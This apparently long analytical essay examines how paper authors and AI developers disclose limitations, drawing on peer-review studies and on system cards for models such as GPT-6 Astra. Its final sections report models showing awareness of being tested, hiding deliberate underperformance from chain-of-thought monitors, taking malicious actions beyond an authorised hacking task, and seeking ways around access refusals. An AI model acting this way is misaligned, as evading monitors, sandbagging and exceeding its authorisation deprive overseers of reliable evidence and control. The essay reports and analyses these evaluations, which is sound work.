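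A language model reviewing a paper may simply repeat the limitations its authors list. In December 2024 Ye and colleagues, in *Are We There Yet?*, tested this on 500 papers with stated limitations. By their measure, reviews by language models were 4.5 times as consistent with the stated limitations as reviews by people. Human reviews of accepted papers overlapped less with those limitations, which Ye and colleagues suggest may be because people reviewing a good paper write more about its strengths.

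Ye and colleagues think authors could use this to manipulate reviews. Suppose an author has tested a method on only one dataset and fears that it will fail on others. In the limitations section, the author instead mentions that the program runs slowly on old computers, having already measured the delay and found a way to shorten it. If the model raises the speed problem, the author has an answer ready, and the more serious problem may go unmentioned. Having a reply ready could help, since Jung and colleagues found that fast and detailed replies to reviewers were associated with higher acceptance for papers with low or middling scores. The author would have disclosed a true limitation and still misled the reader, and it would be hard to prove that they did it on purpose.

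However, the experiment measured overlap between texts and did not establish how repeating a limitation affects a paper's score. If the model lowers the score for each limitation it repeats, authors have more reason to omit limitations than they had with human reviewers. If it repeats limitations without lowering the score, authors have a reason to list many minor ones.

Instructions might affect whether an AI reviewer penalises papers for admitting limitations. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, includes a prompt telling the model that authors should be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations. A model may not follow this instruction, just as a person may not, but it is much easier to check whether a model does. A researcher could submit the same paper with and without its limitations section hundreds of times and compare the scores, without putting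 any author's career at risk.

Language models can also look for limitations that authors left out. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) describes a system in which one program extracts the limitations that the authors state and another criticises the paper as a reviewer would. A third merges the results into one list and labels each item by origin, for example as stated by the authors or inferred by the system. If the system found real flaws without adding many trivial or mistaken ones, editors could use the list to see what authors had not mentioned, which would make hiding a flaw riskier.

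### Why the kind of flaw matters

Reviewers who mark a paper down after reading about a flaw may be reacting to the flaw, not the admission. In that case, they would also have marked it down if they had found the flaw themselves. So how much the admission hurts the author depends a lot on how likely reviewers were to find the flaw anyway.

Suppose that a serious flaw lowers a paper's chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points once reviewers know about it, and by another 10 if they discover that the authors hid it. Admitting the flaw always lowers the chance by 20 points. Hiding it lowers the chance by 30 points if reviewers notice and by nothing if they don't, so admitting it is the better choice only if they would notice more than two times out of three. If the flaw is minor and reduces the chance by only 2 points, with the same 10-point penalty for hiding it, admitting it is the better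 choice if reviewers would notice more than one time in six.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the extra penalty for hiding a flaw does not grow in proportion to the flaw. An author who thinks this way will admit small flaws and hide large ones. The reviewers in the example never punish candour and do punish concealment, but the serious flaws still stay hidden. Reviewers' ability to find flaws matters more than their attitude. Emerson's reviewers missed a lot, but reviewers do raise many criticisms. *BAGELS* (2025) used a language model to extract limitations from papers and their published reviews, and found an average of 8 in each paper and 10 in the reviews. The averages don't show how many of the reviewers' 10 were already among the authors' 8, or how serious the rest were.

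The limitations that authors report are consistent with this reasoning. Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, used language models to classify the limitations sections of 16,067 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at two leading conferences on language technology. By 2025, more than 65% of the sections contained a limitation of scope, such as having tested only one size of model or one language. In contrast, only 7.5% of full-length papers at one of the conferences from 2021 to 2025 contained an admission that a method had performed poorly. A limitation of scope invites further work without undermining the main result, whereas poor performance casts doubt on that result. However, papers whose methods perform badly are also less likely to be accepted, and the data include no rejected papers for comparison.

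Authors also tended to soften what they admitted. Of the passages that directly followed a limitation and were not limitations themselves, 40.2% were plans for future work, compared with 32.8% when the passages were shuffled at random within each paper. Of those that came directly before a limitation, 17.5% reported strong results, compared with 11.8% after shuffling. That rose to 23.3% when the limitation was poor performance. In 90 papers from 2025, the section contained no explicit limitation. Some of these presented one only as a plan, leaving a wider study to future work without saying that their own had been narrow. Thaeprasit and colleagues caution that they inferred these patterns from the order of the passages and cannot confirm what the authors intended. Plans for future work can also be useful to readers. But authors who expected reviewers to welcome plain admissions would have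 less reason to surround them with plans and strong results.

The public seems to reward self-criticism, and other scientists seem to forgive an error that its authors report themselves. This doesn't give much reassurance to someone about to submit a paper, because reviewers judge it first and can keep it out of a good journal. Authors probably fear reviewers too much when the limitation is one of scope, since most of the papers that the two language conferences accepted in 2025 stated one. The fear is reasonable when a flaw undermines the main claim, because even a fair reviewer who learns of it should recommend against publishing that claim. The author could make a smaller claim instead, but that may not be enough to get the paper accepted.

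## Do review and publication rules make scientists more candid?

Authors who expect reviewers to miss a serious flaw have a reason to leave it out. Journals and conferences can respond by asking authors to disclose limitations or by having someone check what they wrote. They can also remove the reward for a good result by agreeing to publish a study before anyone knows how it will turn out. Medicine and psychology have tried all of these, and researchers have run randomised trials of some of them.

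### What changes between submission and publication

To see what review changes, Goodman, Berlin and colleagues compared manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine* with the published articles in 1994. According to *All That Glitters Isn't Gold* (ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues, 2013), their study found that the discussion of limitations was the weakest of 34 aspects of quality at submission. It improved more than most during review but was still among the weaker parts of the published articles.

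In *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations*, Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet (2019) used software to make the same comparison for 446 reports of randomised trials that 28 medical journals published in 2015. One program identified sentences acknowledging a specific limitation. Another measured hedging, the use of words such as "may" and "suggest" that soften a claim.

| | Submitted manuscript | Published article |
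|---|---|---|
| Average number of limitation sentences | 2.48 | 3.87 |
| Papers with no limitation sentence | 202 (45%) | 147 (33%) |
| Hedging score per 100 words | 7.07 | 7.30 |

Of the 202 manuscripts that acknowledged no limitations, 63 acknowledged at least one in their published versions. Eight others had acknowledged limitations but no longer did when published. Hedging barely changed. The researchers read two papers closely and found that reviewers had asked the authors to tone down some statements and make others less speculative, so the effects of these requests on hedging may cancel out.

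The increase in limitation sentences doesn't prove that reviewers caused it, because there was no comparison group of papers that skipped review. The journals typically took more than six months to publish, and a co-author might have spotted a weakness in that time. The size of the increase is also uncertain. When Keserlioglu and colleagues adjusted for the journal's impact factor, the size of its editorial team and whether the authors lived in English-speaking countries, the increase fell to 0.62 sentences. The 95% confidence interval ran from a decrease of 0.23 to an increase of 1.48, so it included no change.

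The sample also contained only papers the journals had accepted. Suppose a journal receives 100 manuscripts that state their limitations and 100 that don't, and accepts 40 of the first group and 60 of the second. If 20 of those 60 add a limitation during review, the share of accepted papers that state one rises from 40% to 60%. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that review made authors more open, even though leaving out limitations had improved their chances of acceptance.

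A later comparison partly avoids this problem by following papers that one journal rejected. According to HealthDay's *Peer review editorial process yield improvements in RCT abstracts* (2025), Kotanidis and colleagues traced 496 trial reports submitted to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. The journal published 156, and other journals published the other 340. On average, the abstracts improved in 0.9 areas of quality. But the study measured the general quality of abstracts, not the disclosure of limitations, and it still left out papers that were never published.

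Many published articles mention no limitations. Ter Riet and colleagues read 300 articles from 30 medical journals, all published in 2007. They found no limitations acknowledged in 81 (27%) and a median of three in the rest. Only 16 articles mentioned one in the abstract. Of the 219 articles that acknowledged limitations, 183 (84%) did not moderate their conclusions in response, much as the invented developer reported a damaging rerun in an appendix and ignored it in the summary. Articles on industry-supported studies acknowledged about 0.65 fewer limitations than others, after adjustment for study type, quality and size, strength of result, and journal.

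Some of these authors may not have noticed any limitations, but others probably had. Keserlioglu and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which Horton surveyed contributors to ten papers in *The Lancet*. When he asked them directly, they often admitted important weaknesses that they had left out of the article. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that asking authors directly can reveal limitations that their papers omit.

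### What reviewers ask for

Not all reviewers' requests make a paper more candid. In *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, Hopewell, Witt and colleagues (2018) surveyed authors who had just published a randomised trial in one of 18 leading medical journals. Of the 258 who replied, 60 said that editors or reviewers had asked them to change their conclusions. Fifty-three were asked for more caution and only two for a stronger conclusion. Nearly all complied. About half of those who had to change their conclusions said that one motive was to avoid rejection, so the power to reject can also push authors towards more modest conclusions.

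The same pressure can make a paper less transparent. Editors or reviewers asked 94 of the authors for extra analyses, often of subgroups of patients, and 83 agreed. In 72 of the 94 cases, the published article did not indicate that the extra analysis was unplanned. Unplanned analyses easily produce false findings. If a drug does nothing and researchers test it separately in 20 unrelated subgroups, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level is about 64%. A reader who knows that the researchers chose the subgroup afterwards can allow for that risk.

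Only 29% of the authors whom Hopewell and colleagues contacted replied, and all of them had published their paper in a leading journal. Authors whose papers were rejected may have had a worse experience. Hopewell and colleagues also cite an earlier study of trial reports, which found that reviewers missed more omissions than they detected.

### Reminders and expert checkers

Reviewers may miss omissions because nobody tells them what to look for. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) used two randomised trials to test whether a reminder helps. For a random half of the manuscripts, the journal emailed reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often report badly, and asked them to check for these items and request any that were missing. The other half went through the usual review.

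Neither trial found an improvement. In the first, which covered articles reporting trial results at seven journals, the articles adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items with the reminder and 66.6% without it, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (confidence interval −2.6 to 8.0). In the second, which covered published trial plans at one journal, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. More than half the items in that trial were still inadequately reported, so there was plenty of room to improve. Together, the two analyses included 421 published papers.

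The items concerned how researchers planned or ran a trial, so these experiments do not directly measure whether authors admit weaknesses. But missing details can conceal weaknesses, and reviewers who do not ask about a specific item on a list seem unlikely to question a vague limitations section. Speich and colleagues suggest that reviewers, who are unpaid and busy, may not want more tasks and may know the guidelines no better than authors do. Reviewers may also have asked for the missing details, and authors may not have responded properly.

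Speich and colleagues describe a 2016 trial in which researchers gave authors a writing tool based on the guidelines. The tool did not make the published articles more complete either.

Adding a person to check papers has worked better. A trial at the Spanish medical journal *Medicina Clínica* tested a checklist and an additional statistical reviewer, separately and together. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* reports that the additional reviewer raised the quality score by about 5.5 points, equivalent to one more point out of five on several aspects of the paper. The checklist had no clear effect. The comparison group had two clinical reviewers, so the benefit might have come from having a third reader rather than from that reader's knowledge of statistics.

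*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined this trial with another by the same team at the same journal. Across 105 manuscripts, adding a statistical reviewer improved quality by 0.58 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98). If the scores follow a bell curve, an average manuscript with the extra reviewer would be better than about 72% of those without one. The interval is wide, and results from one journal may not apply to others.

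Two further trials added a reviewer who checked papers against reporting guidelines. Speich and colleagues call the resulting improvement strong. *Effect of using report guidelines during peer review on final manuscript quality* (2011), a note on the earlier trial from the European editors' association, EASE, calls it moderate. EASE adds that authors struggled to meet high standards so late in their research and should know the guidelines from the start. A reviewer can insist that authors explain how they chose their patients, but by then it is too late to change the selection.

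Expert checkers cost money, so journals would have preferred the email to work. The checkers also have to rely on what authors give them. Ter Riet and colleagues point out that authors may be the only people who know about a problem that arose during the study. They imagine a trial in which later analysis shows that the drug contained only 10% of the intended active ingredient. If the authors leave that analysis out, even a very good statistician may find nothing wrong with the paper.

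### Registering the plan

Reviewers can check a paper more easily when they can compare it with what the researchers planned to do. In trial registration, researchers record the main details of a trial in a public database, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which the United States opened in February 2000. These details include the primary outcome, the main measure they will use to judge the treatment. Without this record, a team that hoped to prevent heart attacks but only lowered blood pressure could write its paper as though lowering blood pressure had always been the aim.

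*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). All of the later teams had registered their trials before publishing, while none of the earlier teams had.

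The two groups therefore differ in date as well as in registration, and anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin examined several possibilities. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64% used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Industry involvement was very common in the later trials and should have produced more positive results. Unpublished failures were an unlikely explanation because nearly all trials of this size get published, and leaving failures out would have made the results look better. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that fewer effective new heart drugs were available to test.

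The study's most persuasive evidence is that in 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If they had been free to present those measures as their main result, as many as 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have claimed success, almost exactly the same share as in the earlier trials. Switching outcomes could therefore have produced the earlier success rate, though this doesn't prove that the earlier teams did so. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome, whereas all the later ones did.

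Registration does not work by itself, because researchers can change the entry or ignore it. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials* notes that researchers changed the primary outcome of a substantial proportion of registered trials after the listed start and completion dates, and links such changes to significant results. Hopewell and colleagues describe the COMPare project, which checked 67 trials published in the top five medical journals in late 2015 and early 2016 against their registrations or protocols. It found 354 planned outcomes that the authors had not reported and 357 new ones that they had added without saying so, an average of more than five of each per trial. The journals had published the trials with these discrepancies even though the records were available to check.

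Showing reviewers what researchers registered may not be enough to make papers more candid. Speich and colleagues cite a trial by Jones and colleagues in which reviewers received the registered primary outcome along with the manuscript. The published outcomes matched the registered ones no more often than before.

### Accepting a paper before the results exist

A registered report is a paper that a journal accepts based on its plan, before the results are known. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the format began at the journal *Cortex* in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it. Reviewers judge the question and the methods. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the finished paper whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the agreed methods and discuss the findings appropriately. Authors can still add unplanned analyses. Since a null result no longer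 threatens publication, authors have less reason to hide it or to search the data for something more exciting.

In 2021, Scheel and colleagues compared registered reports with ordinary psychology papers by recording whether the results supported the first hypothesis each paper tested. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports.

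If the two groups had tested equally promising hypotheses with equally good methods, 44 of every 100 ordinary studies would have deserved a positive result. For 96% of the published ones to be positive, only two to four of the 56 failures could have been published as failures. Researchers would have had to leave the rest unpublished or present them as successes.

But the hypotheses in the two groups may not have been equally promising. A scientist who doubts a famous finding and wants to retest it has good reason to choose a format that guarantees publication, while one with a strong hunch and encouraging early data may see no need for it. If scientists choose this way, registered reports would contain more negative results even if everyone reported honestly. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) accepts that the gap is consistent with less selective reporting, fewer false positives or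 both, but cautions that an observational comparison cannot show which mechanism produced it. A journal could find out more by randomly giving the guarantee to half of the authors who apply to write a registered report.

In ordinary preregistration, researchers post their hypotheses and methods online before collecting data, but the journal still decides whether to publish after seeing the results. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, and excluded registered reports. They had expected fewer positive results among the preregistered studies but did not find this. Two earlier comparisons had found fewer (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%), but both had counted registered reports among the preregistered studies.

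The contrast suggests that the promise of publication matters more than the plan, but there are other explanations. Van den Akker and colleagues found that the preregistered studies tended to have larger samples, which detect real effects more often, and this could have masked a fall in false positives. Those studies had also all earned a prize or a badge as published papers, so any that failed and went unpublished are missing. Registered reports also differ from preregistration in that reviewers can improve the plan before the work begins.

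*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and saw no difference in novelty or creativity. This is encouraging for journals, since one worry about registered reports is that they will be dull. However, the scientists who volunteered for an unfamiliar format may have been unusually careful.

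### Rules in machine learning

Machine-learning conferences have mostly relied on asking authors to disclose limitations. NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist covering limitations, assumptions and experimental details, and tells reviewers not to penalise honest admissions. Nobody appears to have tested whether reviewers follow that instruction. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences specialise in language technology, requires papers to include a limitations section.

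A checklist does not guarantee that the paper itself contains a limitations section. In a bachelor's thesis, *Analysis of results in the ML research field*, Predoi (2026) examined 78 papers from NeurIPS 2024 and found such a section in 48. Human annotators counted 137 limitations in those sections, nearly three per paper. They counted only 17 in the other 30 papers, so they found none in at least 13 of them. This is weak evidence about the conference as a whole because the sample was small, the annotators were not specialists in every topic, and Predoi removed the completed checklists before the analysis, which excluded any limitations mentioned only there. Authors who are more open may also be more likely to write a separate section.

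Some of the compulsory limitations sections that Thaeprasit and colleagues classified contained no explicit limitation. An editor can easily check that a section exists, but judging whether it contains the limitation that matters takes much longer, and a large conference has thousands of papers to review.

Language models could do some of this checking, but authors may learn to game them. Predoi cites an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues at NeurIPS 2024 in which a language model helped authors with the checklist. Authors could manipulate the model into approving their answers without adding what was missing from the paper.

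Neither the checklist nor the compulsory section removes the reward for beating a rival method. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations describing fluids. In 93% of them, the researchers claimed to do better than traditional methods, but 79% of those claims, or about 60 articles, relied on a weak baseline, meaning a poor version of the traditional method. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning does not do better. A limitations section could mention the weak baseline, but that would undercut the reason for publishing the paper.

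### How each rule changes the author's choice

The earlier invented example shows why these rules have such different effects. In that example, admitting a serious flaw lowers the chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points, and an author does better to admit it only if reviewers would otherwise notice it more than two-thirds of the time.

Asking for a limitations section doesn't change authors' incentives unless they face a larger penalty for leaving something out. If a conference raised the penalty for concealment from 10 points to 40, authors would do better to admit a flaw whenever reviewers had more than a one-in-three chance of noticing it. But to impose that penalty, the conference would need evidence that the authors knew about the flaw, and an incomplete section isn't evidence of that.

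Checking raises the chance that an author who hides a flaw will be caught. If a statistical reviewer increased that chance from 50% to 75%, a calculating author who had planned to hide the flaw would admit it instead. Checking works for mistakes that are visible in the manuscript, the data or a registered plan, but it has little effect on problems that only the research team saw.

A registered report reduces the 20-point loss itself. A null result does not count against the author, and if reviewers find a flaw in the plan, the author can fix it before collecting data. The protection is weaker for problems that arise later. The journal promises publication only if authors follow the agreed methods, so admitting a departure from them may put publication at risk. The team whose drug contained a tenth of the intended dose could safely report that its patients did not recover, but would still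 have a reason to keep quiet about the dose.

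## What do AI developers' reports disclose, and what do they leave out?

A scientist who hides a flaw in a paper still needs an editor to accept it, but AI developers publish their own system cards, and nobody outside can require changes. Readers have to judge for themselves whether the numbers in a card are accurate and whether they support the developer's conclusion.

### Are the numbers accurate?

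Anyone with access to a released model can rerun a public test on it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It took the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared its own score for that model with the published one.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
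|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences between the reported scores and Epoch AI's own was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the other seven developers reported higher scores than Epoch AI found, and across all seven the reported scores averaged 1.1 points higher. Chance could easily produce an excess of that size, but the test also could not detect small exaggerations. Given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's scores, a developer would have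 had to overstate its result by roughly 4 to 6 points for the difference to be significant.

The comparison covers only one test and one model per developer. Developers also have good reason to report their scores on this test accurately, because a false score would be easy to expose. But outsiders cannot repeat many of the safety tests in a system card, often because the questions are secret.

A developer can also mislead readers by publishing only its best score, even if that score is accurate. Suppose it tests ten versions of a model that are all equally good, and chance typically moves each score up or down by about 2.5 points. Publishing only the highest score would overstate the model's ability by 3.8 points on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some developers had privately tested several versions on a public ranking, where users vote for the better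 of two chatbots' answers, and published only the best result.

The choice of test format can unintentionally mislead readers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its model o3. OpenAI tested troubleshooting in virology laboratories using an easy format, where the model had to pick one correct answer per question. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format, where they had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's figures were correct and it had stated the format, but the easy format may have missed the improvement. SecureBio recommended the harder format only after OpenAI had published its report, so this was not concealment.

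### What the 2025 reports told readers

Reed and colleagues found this example while comparing three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge. STREAM lists what outsiders need to know to judge such a test. Developers should explain which threat the test is relevant to, how many questions it has and who graded the answers. They should say which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards, and how they tried to bring out its full ability. They should also give the uncertainty in the model's scores, compare its performance with that of human experts, and say what results would have changed their conclusion. STREAM has 28 criteria, or 23 if each set of alternatives, such as human and automated grading, counts as one.

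| Report | Published | Criteria at least partly met | An important gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | How the easier format might have affected the virology scores |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 22 May 2025 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | A sample question from a private test on biological weapons |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 June 2025 | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Scores for human experts |

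The developers could have improved their reports by copying each other. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one developer had met the criterion at least partly, and for eight of those, at least one had met it in full. On the virology test, only Google DeepMind gave the uncertainty in its scores, but it left out expert scores, which the other two included.

None of the three developers met the other seven criteria. They gave no sample questions, which matter most when a test is secret. Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions on biological weapons, so readers could not tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. No developer fully described its elicitation or said what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues accept that some details could help attackers or competitors, so they suggest blacking out the sensitive parts of a sample question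 and letting an outside party see the full elicitation details and vouch for them publicly.

All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, so they were applying their own idea of a good report. They tried to limit the effect of personal judgement by having two people assess most of the tests separately and by inviting the companies to object before publication. They also deliberately chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse.

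### Do the results support the conclusions?

Google DeepMind left expert scores out of its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compared the model's results on six tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that the model had improved but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts because they took a harder version of the test than the model did.

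Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the level of danger covered by its policy. That may have been right, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. But if a model that matches experts on every test is still safe, readers need to know why, and what result would count as unsafe. Otherwise the developer could draw the same conclusion from almost any score.

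Weak elicitation usually makes a model look less capable than it is, so it mainly undermines reassuring conclusions. Testers can be fairly confident in the result if the model crosses a danger threshold anyway, but if it falls short, they may only have shown that they didn't try hard enough. A developer that wants to rule out a danger therefore has to say much more about its elicitation than one that accepts that the danger exists and adds safeguards.

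Developers can make their conclusions easier to check by setting thresholds in advance. Anthropic had published thresholds for many of its tests in 2025, and OpenAI used them internally. Reed and colleagues wanted developers to also explain how results from several tests would combine. They acknowledged that a developer might reasonably prefer to weigh all the evidence together, because the science is young and a fixed rule could be wrong. A developer could still publish in advance the pattern of results that would worry it, and explain any later change of mind.

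### Why a detailed report may not be candid

A checklist such as STREAM mainly measures transparency, meaning how much a developer tells the public. The hypothetical developer that hid its damaging rerun could have met most of the criteria. Leaving out the rerun would have lost it credit under one criterion, which asks for results from alternative test conditions, but the graders still would not have known that the rerun existed. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, is a weak measure of candour for the same reason.

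A report's length is a poor guide to how much it discloses. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro with Anthropic's 150-page system card for Claude Opus 4.5. He much preferred the longer document, but complained that both companies mentioned tests they had learned from and then withheld the results.

The cards that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2026 admit some limitations that changed the stated conclusion and others that did not.

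### OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, when it released Astra, its most capable public model. OpenAI had by then switched to the harder format of the virology test. It reported that Astra scored 56% on 322 questions, above a threshold of 31% based on the scores of 36 experts.

In the biology section, OpenAI admits that Astra's raw scores can understate its knowledge, because it refuses some questions about dangerous subjects. Astra scored 63% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the threshold of 80%, but 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. With that adjustment, Astra was above the threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology, meaning it could give a novice meaningful help with a known threat. Readers can see the direction of the error, its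 greatest possible size and what OpenAI did about it. But the admission had little consequence for OpenAI, since the safeguards for High capability were already in place.

OpenAI was less specific about a limitation that might have led to stricter safeguards. Its next level, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert create a new kind of biological threat. Astra fell below the threshold on all four tests, and OpenAI concluded that the model did not need Critical safeguards. OpenAI tested a version trained not to refuse, which removed one source of error. But it warned that its evaluations give a lower bound, because other prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more ability, and it did not estimate how much more. On a test of predicting how well modified virus shells would assemble, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, and readers cannot tell whether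 those changes would close the gap.

The thresholds are uncertain too. OpenAI called them preliminary and said that three were difficult to set, even after surveying 14 outside experts. It still states its conclusion without qualification. It also gives no rule for combining the four results, so readers don't know whether one score above its threshold would have changed that conclusion.

OpenAI handled a problem with one of its hacking tests better. Astra got a perfect score on a set of known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of them during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then broke in using a different one it recalled. OpenAI built a second test from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also watched Astra break into a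 fully protected browser without their help. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, so any remaining inflation in the scores would have made the company too cautious.

The most important limitations concern OpenAI's claim that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol, meaning it is more likely to act as people intend and respect the limits they set. Part of the evidence comes from a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks based on work by OpenAI's staff. An automated monitor checked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's responses, 53% fewer than the 73 it flagged for Sol.

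Astra might have behaved better because it suspected a test. Its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, showed signs of suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. To check whether this explained the difference, OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such signs, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The check is useful, but it can't rule out suspicions that the model never wrote down.

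Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, was more doubtful about its own results. In its tests, Astra's output showed explicit awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model was allowed. Apollo had only three days for the work, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. OpenAI included this opinion in the card but didn't soften the claim in the summary.

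OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought gave monitors less evidence of misbehaviour than Sol's did. Monitors that also had access to the model's actions still did worse on Astra across most output lengths. This affects the coding simulation, because a monitor decided which responses counted as misbehaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that it caught all of Sol's serious violations but only half of Astra's. The true totals would be 73 for Sol and 68 for Astra, and nearly all of the improvement would disappear. The real detection rate may be much better. OpenAI advises readers to consider the limits of monitoring when interpreting its alignment results, but doesn't estimate how many violations the monitor missed.

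Other results indicate that at least part of the improvement is probably real. In one test, OpenAI checked whether the models looked for a way around warnings such as a refusal of access. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built the test after Astra's training had finished, so Astra could not have practised on it.

OpenAI disclosed the decline in monitorability, its term for the ability of monitors to detect bad behaviour, in the card's opening summary. It said it was releasing the model anyway because the alignment tests had made it confident enough. But another experiment in the card weakens that reasoning. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought detected less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable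 to catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it cheats of its own accord, but it does mean that good test results are weaker evidence than they would be for a model that was easier to monitor.

The company says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it doesn't specify that limit in the card. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell whether a future model has crossed it.

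OpenAI's advertising for Astra leaves out some of the caution in the card. At launch, OpenAI announced that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new test, compared with 48% for Sol without its usual safeguards. In the card, OpenAI warns that the zero rate does not show that Astra would respect every limit in real use, because the test covered only two planted targets during unusually hard hacking challenges.

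The card also includes a less flattering result from a different test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside its assignment in 60 of 499 samples, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute noted that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and might behave differently in reality. Even with that caveat, the 12% result would tell a customer deciding how much freedom to give the model more than the 0% result alone.

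### Anthropic's cards of the same month

Anthropic raised its overall assessment of alignment risk in the summer of 2026. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the company's view that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, posed "very low" alignment risk, and said that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. On 1 September, the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low. Anthropic said it had become less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

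This admission changed the stated conclusion, and Anthropic reported the change in the executive summary. But the summary attaches no probability to "low" or "very low", so readers can't tell how much more worried Anthropic became. The change came from incidents rather than from the routine tests before release, which had apparently made Anthropic more confident than it should have been. Anthropic still released Fable 5.1.

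Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, keeps the assessment at "low". On biology, Anthropic concludes that the model could help someone make known weapons but has not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel ones. Anthropic uses the model's weaknesses to argue that it is safe. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several failings that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and these limited its ability to replace scarce human experts.

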